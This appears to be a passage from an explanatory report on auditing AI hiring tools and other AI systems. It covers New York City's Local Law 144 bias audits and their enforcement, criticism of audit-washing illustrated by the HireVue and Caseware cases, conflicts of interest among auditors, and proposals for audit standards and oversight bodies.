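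The study can't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers for which it found no report were breaking the law. An employer with no report might not use a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have hidden the report somewhere obscure. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for New York jobs, which may be the law's clearest effect on anyone's behaviour.

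The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends to applicants after they apply.

Nearly all the published results were good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports below 0.80. Either the tools were fair, or employers with bad results kept them private. Employers would have a financial reason to do so, because the law's fines for a single continuing violation come to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more and the published ratio could be used as evidence.

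Interviews with auditors support the second explanation. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues conducted them for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study that also analysed public comments on the draft rules. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. Interviewees also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below the four-fifths threshold. They complained that data was hard to get, and worried that loose rules would let bad actors choose whichever data looked best.

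Of these methods, only interviews can uncover unpublished audits, but they can't establish how many there are. Auditors also have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, which would bring them more clients, although admitting that their own clients withhold results does little to promote their services.

### Faults in the law and faults in the audits

Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each produced 20% of the reports, more than any other auditor, and BABL AI produced 16%. At least one ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%.

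Missing data was the biggest problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded sex or race, and in several these applicants far outnumbered those with complete records. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could change the results. The earlier example, for instance, could also have included 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 60/200 = 0.30 and their impact ratio 0.60. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the rate would be 110/200 = 0.55 and the ratio 1.10.

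If the applicants whose sex or race is unknown all belonged to one group, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.80. This is an extreme assumption, as the researchers acknowledge. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Both figures show that some of the reassuring ratios prove little, but neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

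Much of this results from the law itself. It only requires auditors to state how many applicants are missing. It also lets them leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of all ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Several employers can pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. Auditors have complained about the rules too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), of the audit firm Eticas, built software to automate the audits and described problems with the law's data requirements and metrics in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

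Auditors were responsible for other faults. The law allows invented "test data" when there isn't enough real data, but one audit generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which the law doesn't require. Random scores guarantee good ratios and provide no information about the tool. Some reports gave selection rates that didn't match the counts in the same table. BABL AI declared that tools had "passed", including one for which most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had given a failing result.

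BABL AI has also done more than the law requires. Its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on Harver's soft-skills test, includes sections on governance and risk assessment, and a statement about the auditor's independence. Most auditors stayed close to the minimum, and nearly every audit examined only the groups the law lists.

It is sometimes unclear whether the auditor or its client is to blame for an incomplete audit. Wright and colleagues found that Holistic AI's audit for the property company Lendlease gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity, which the law requires. They don't explain the omission. Lendlease may not have collected the data, in which case no auditor could have calculated the ratios.

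### The state's review of enforcement

The city left enforcement largely to complaints from the public, but an applicant who doesn't know a tool exists won't complain about it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised how the city handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance.

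A city department checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) and AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

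This is good evidence that the city's checks were poor, since both teams looked at the same companies. It is weaker evidence about employers, because the violations were only potential and 32 companies is a small sample. The review also didn't test the hiring tools, so it doesn't show whether any of them were biased.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI is one of the busiest auditors under the law and stands to gain from tougher enforcement. The city's main promise is to look for violations instead of waiting for complaints. In April 2026, RiskTemplate still described tougher enforcement as yet to come.

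Proactive checks could catch employers that have commissioned an audit and hidden it. They would be less effective against employers that say the law doesn't cover them, because an investigator would have to establish how much weight a recruiter gives a score. They also wouldn't improve the audits themselves, which still follow the calculations the city adopted in 2023.

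## The charge of audit-washing and the replies to it

New York's law sets no pass mark, yet companies have advertised passing its audits. Critics call the wider problem "audit-washing", which means using a weak or ill-defined audit to get credit for being responsible, or to provide cover for harmful or illegal practices. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu (2022) set out the charge in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a paper for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. They still think auditing could change technology as much as financial audits changed business, provided people can agree on what an audit is.

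### How an audit can mislead

Goodman and Tréhu accept the case for private auditors. Outsiders usually can't see how an algorithm reaches its decisions, and publishing a machine-learning system's code doesn't help them much. An auditor can investigate on their behalf and report, for example, whether the system is accurate or whether it discriminates. Regulators often lack the capacity to do this themselves, so private auditors fill a real gap.

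Their objection starts from the word "audit", which can mean anything from a company's assessment of itself to a rigorous review by independent experts with access to the data. To judge an audit, a reader has to know who did it, what they examined, its purpose, and the methods and criteria they used. Without agreed criteria, a company can pick easy ones. A customer who reads that a product is "independently audited" may assume that the auditor checked more than they did. The company gets credit it hasn't earned, and a regulator may not ask questions it otherwise would have.

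Some of their evidence comes from other kinds of audit. When American companies settle privacy cases with the Federal Trade Commission, they often have to hire an outside assessor, who measures them against goals the companies set themselves. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period. In Facebook's civil rights audit of 2020, independent auditors wrote a scathing 89-page report, but Facebook said it wouldn't make every change they asked for, and nobody could force it to.

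These cases show that a clean report can mislead and that a critical one can achieve little. They don't show that a weak audit is worse than none, which would take evidence that somebody relied on one and became less careful as a result. MacCarthy, interviewed for HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), thought it would be a bigger mistake to wait a decade or two for a perfect method when hiring software could already be given the four-fifths test. But a fairness test like New York's can't rule out the risk Sloane raised in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, that an audit can legitimise a product based on "dangerous pseudoscience".

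### HireVue's audit by ORCAA

HireVue's software scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and games. The company faced heavy criticism in 2019 for analysing applicants' faces and later hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, to look for bias. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) is eight pages long and unusually frank about what ORCAA didn't do.

ORCAA examined one use of the software, a set of ready-made tests for early-career applicants. The software scored applicants in eight areas, such as problem solving and adaptability, and ranked them. The top group went on to an in-person interview, the bottom group was rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest. ORCAA didn't cover the custom tests HireVue builds for particular employers.

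ORCAA called its method "an extended conversation". It read HireVue's documents and interviewed staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It then ranked their concerns and agreed a list of fixes with HireVue. ORCAA didn't examine the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). The numbers it used came from HireVue. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said the company hadn't limited ORCAA's access and had supplied every analysis ORCAA asked for.

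The audit did turn up a real problem. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how many videos went to a person. (ORCAA gives no figures on whether the affected candidates then got better or worse results.)

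ORCAA concluded that the tests "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It reached this view while HireVue was still studying how accents affected scores, and it took HireVue's word on which fixes were complete.

HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable conclusion in a press release and described the audited case as "representative", although ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, used a narrower phrase, "a representative pre-built assessment", which is easier to reconcile with ORCAA's report. The press release also stated that the audit concerned early-career hiring, so readers could have inferred that its scope was limited.

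In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Alex Engler accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. Kevin Parker, then HireVue's chief executive, disputed this, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

They also disagreed about access. HireVue said the report was public, but VentureBeat found that readers first had to sign a legal agreement. Engler called it a nondisclosure agreement, as did Goodman and Tréhu. The report could still be called public, since anyone willing to sign could read it, but a reader who has to promise confidentiality may not be free to quote it or compare it with another, which defeats much of the purpose of publishing it. In April 2022, HR Brew described the report as available for download and didn't mention an agreement.

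The case fits one part of the definition of audit-washing, because HireVue took more credit than such a narrow audit could support. Most of the fault lies in the publicity, since ORCAA stated the limits of its work. None of the critics showed that the audit covered up unlawful discrimination.

Engler contrasted it with an audit of pymetrics, another maker of hiring tests, by researchers at Northeastern University. The researchers examined source code and data for seven models, were paid before delivering results, and kept the right to publish. Engler suggested that they could afford to be thorough because they had other income. This is plausible, but two audits can't establish it. The pymetrics audit also drew an open letter of protest because pymetrics employees had co-written the published paper.

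### Caseware's low-risk rating

In February 2025 Caseware (2025), which sells software to accountants, announced that its digital assistant AiDA had received a "low-risk rating" from Holistic AI's governance platform. The evaluation covered transparency, efficacy, robustness and privacy, but apparently not bias, which Holistic AI offers to test. Bias probably matters less in an accounting assistant than in a hiring tool, though.

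The announcement's subheading says that the assessment "confirms" the security of confidential client information and the reliability of AiDA's answers. The text below it says only that Caseware has taken "sufficient steps" to mitigate key risks. It mentions "significant qualitative and quantitative testing" but doesn't explain what the tests were, how often AiDA gave a wrong answer, or what separates low risk from medium. An accountant deciding whether to put a client's tax records into AiDA couldn't check Holistic AI's conclusion from the announcement.

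Outsiders can't tell from this evidence whether the testing was careful. Caseware may have received a detailed report and had good reasons to keep it private, and it called the exercise an evaluation, not an audit. Outsiders can judge Holistic AI's audit of Wikipedia much better, because the law required the client to publish it.

Caseware was also a customer for Holistic AI's software. Holistic AI's *Caseware AiDA* describes the platform as "an integral part of its IT environment" and says it continues to monitor AiDA and raise alerts. Both companies nevertheless called the evaluation independent. Holistic AI had a commercial reason to want Caseware's product to do well, and a good rating also advertised the platform that produced it.

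### Three possible conflicts of interest

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason not to upset that company. Accountants face the same temptation, but Engler points out that their reputations can suffer when a client collapses, as EY's did after it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at the payments company Wirecard. A company with a biased algorithm seldom collapses, so an auditor who missed the bias may never suffer similar damage. Holistic AI has this conflict of interest, as does every auditor paid by the companies it audits. It is harder to establish how much the conflict changes auditors' conclusions. Albert reported that X replaced a critical auditor, but X's reasons remain unknown.

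An auditor that also sells its client other services may hesitate to criticise a customer whose software subscription is up for renewal, or may have to judge controls that it helped to design. Holistic AI has this potential conflict. An April 2025 copy of its *Press Releases* page lists the governance platform and audits side by side in the menu, and Caseware used the platform while advertising Holistic AI's verdict. There is no sign that the Wikimedia Foundation was a software customer, and the DSA forbids related sales for a year before and after an audit. But under the European Union's detailed rules, the audited platform is expected to verify its auditor's independence, even though it would benefit most from a friendly auditor.

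ORCAA's work for HireVue raised a similar question. HireVue's press release promised that the two would continue to collaborate on improving HireVue's products.

**Arguing for laws that require audits.** In 2021, Holistic AI co-founder Adriano Koshiyama and other researchers proposed broad requirements for auditing AI. The company has also published an article on "the need for independent third-party AI audits" that mentions its own audit of Wikipedia. People at three competing audit startups, including ORCAA, told VentureBeat that they also wanted mandatory audits. This is the easiest of the three conflicts for outsiders to handle, because they can check a public argument for themselves. Many people who don't sell audits, including Engler, also want stronger regulation.

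Holistic AI's stated safeguards are mostly principles. *The argument for holistic AI audits* (Chatterjee, Hilliard and Gulley, 2023), written by company staff, describes auditors as "free from conflicts of interest". Holistic AI calls its New York audits "fully independent and impartial", and its glossary rules out prior ties between auditor and client. A published promise not to audit its software customers would be much easier to check.

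Engler proposed rules of that kind, under which the auditor would be paid before delivering the results, have no other financial relationship with the client, and be free to publish except for narrow exceptions agreed in advance. The Caseware evaluation would break the rule against other financial relationships.

### What auditors reported about their own work

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) tried to map the whole field in *Who Audits the Auditors?*. They catalogued 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed leading practitioners and collected 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and most lived in the United States, so the percentages for auditors are rough.

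Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results, even though 82% of all respondents wanted the law to require at least some disclosure. O'Neil explained the difficulty: "I can't demand [disclosure]. [Clients] simply won't hire me." A legal duty to publish would solve this, because clients could no longer hire a competitor who disclosed less. The auditors respondents most admired had published their work.

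Auditors also had little power over how companies responded to their findings. About 80% had recommended changes that the company didn't make, and 65% couldn't get a commitment to fix problems by a set time. More than half of the second-party auditors lacked access to data or technical details they needed. An honest auditor can therefore contribute to audit-washing if the client withholds information, ignores the recommendations and then advertises the audit.

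Almost all respondents (95%) wanted mandatory audits, but accrediting auditors was among their least popular ideas, and 75 people ranked it last. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommended considering accreditation, but warned that it could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups. Respondents split almost evenly over whether the law should define an audit precisely. O'Neil feared that a legal definition would be too narrow, which is roughly what happened in New York.

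*Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) draws lessons from audits in other industries. When companies' environmental and social records are audited, vague criteria can turn certificates into "cheap talk". The paper also found precedents for auditors being compromised by the companies that choose and pay them. Its proposals include a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which would help decide what needs an audit, and an oversight board to accredit outside auditors and help them get access.

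Companies object that access would expose trade secrets. Goodman and Tréhu describe a proposal by Ben Wagner and colleagues for an intermediary, independent of both the government and the company, to handle the sensitive data. Another option is to let auditors work inside the company under a published confidentiality agreement, so that readers know what the auditors can't tell them.

### Would broader or stricter audits help?

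Chatterjee, Hilliard and Gulley of Holistic AI think the main problem is that audits are too narrow. New York's audits look at a tool's results but not at how it produced them. An employer could secretly adjust applicants' scores by race until the impact ratios looked fair and still get an excellent audit, even though American civil rights law forbids such adjustments. Auditors under the DSA, by contrast, examine a platform's procedures but don't have to test whether they work. The three would combine the two approaches and give auditors access to documents and the model.

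They are right about both laws, and a combined audit would also have been more informative about HireVue. But a broader audit doesn't determine who sets the criteria or who reads the result, and Holistic AI's own clients can still choose a narrow one.

Lam and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose copying financial audit instead. The company makes specific claims about its system, and the auditor checks the evidence for them against criteria fixed in advance, then gives a formal opinion. Shea Brown, a co-author, founded BABL AI, which works in much the same way. In its letter on Harver's hiring test, BABL AI (2025) gives an opinion on Harver's claims about bias testing. It aims for "reasonable assurance", as most DSA auditors do.

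This method makes it clearer what an opinion covers. It still needs good criteria, and BABL AI acknowledges that no generally accepted ones exist, so it lists the standards it used. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how to measure fairness and that it isn't obvious who should settle the disagreement. They also warn that auditors under the New York law have an incentive to meet only the minimum rules on independence, and that the resulting appearance of rigour can encourage audit-washing.

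The best practical defence of commercial auditors is that governments may do worse. New York City's inspectors missed most of the potential violations that the state's reviewers later found, and few public bodies employ people who can test a machine-learning model. Private firms can build that expertise and spread its cost over many clients, including small software companies that couldn't afford to keep such specialists on staff. But a regulator that can't test a model may also struggle to recognise a bad audit, so it needs some expertise of its own or a specialist body to supervise the auditors.

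Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue for a permanent board that would keep revising audit standards. They think writing fixed standards can do harm, because the standards multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. ChatGPT gained new underlying models and new ways of interacting with users within a year, so an audit designed for its first version would soon have missed important risks. The board would include representatives of the public, regulators and developers. It would direct auditors to examine how a company collects data, trains models and handles safety concerns, as well as the finished product.

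Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report serious problems even if the company fixes them before release, because a quiet repair hides how the company works and stops others learning from the mistake. This conflicts with common commercial practice. In Holistic AI's standard method, described on the UK government's site, auditors recommend fixes and then declare that the improved system conforms. A client may well prefer that, but a reader of the final declaration might never learn how bad the system originally was. ORCAA did better on this point, since it listed each concern and said whether HireVue had dealt with it.

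The case for a board is strongest for large general-purpose models, which change quickly. It is weaker for a hiring tool that calculates the same score every year, where a fixed test would already be an improvement. Manheim and colleagues rely mainly on comparisons with aviation, nuclear power, medicines and accounting. Companies in those industries have sometimes gained too much influence over the rules. The same could happen with a board, and it wouldn't stop clients from choosing and paying their auditors.

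*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and proposes an oversight institution that could accredit auditors, withdraw their credentials and fine them. A second auditor could check their work by repeating an audit with the same access. That would be expensive, but it would provide direct evidence of quality, which a code of conduct can't.

### Standards in late 2026

Existing international standards mostly concern organisations, and British policy has started with individual auditors. Neither provides an agreed way to audit an AI system.

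| Scheme | What it covers | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages its AI | Whether a particular system is fair, accurate or safe |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | The bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 | How to test an AI system, and how to judge auditors who don't issue these certificates |
| UK assurance roadmap (2025) | Professional standards for individuals, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics | Which audit methods to approve, when to accredit whole firms, and who should choose and pay the auditor |

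ISO/IEC 42006 addresses one of the conflicts of interest. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard that bars certifiers from selling advice on management systems. But the organisation seeking a certificate still pays for it, and neither standard governs a New York bias audit, a DSA audit or a private evaluation like Caseware's.

The European Union has asked its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the AI Act. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warned that the standards would take longer still, with codes of practice filling part of the gap.

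Researchers haven't settled on a method either. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), an August review of work on auditing AI systems made of several connected parts, found that over half the documents didn't specify the auditor's role and that about two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals. It concluded that the field's audits were closer to ordinary evaluations.
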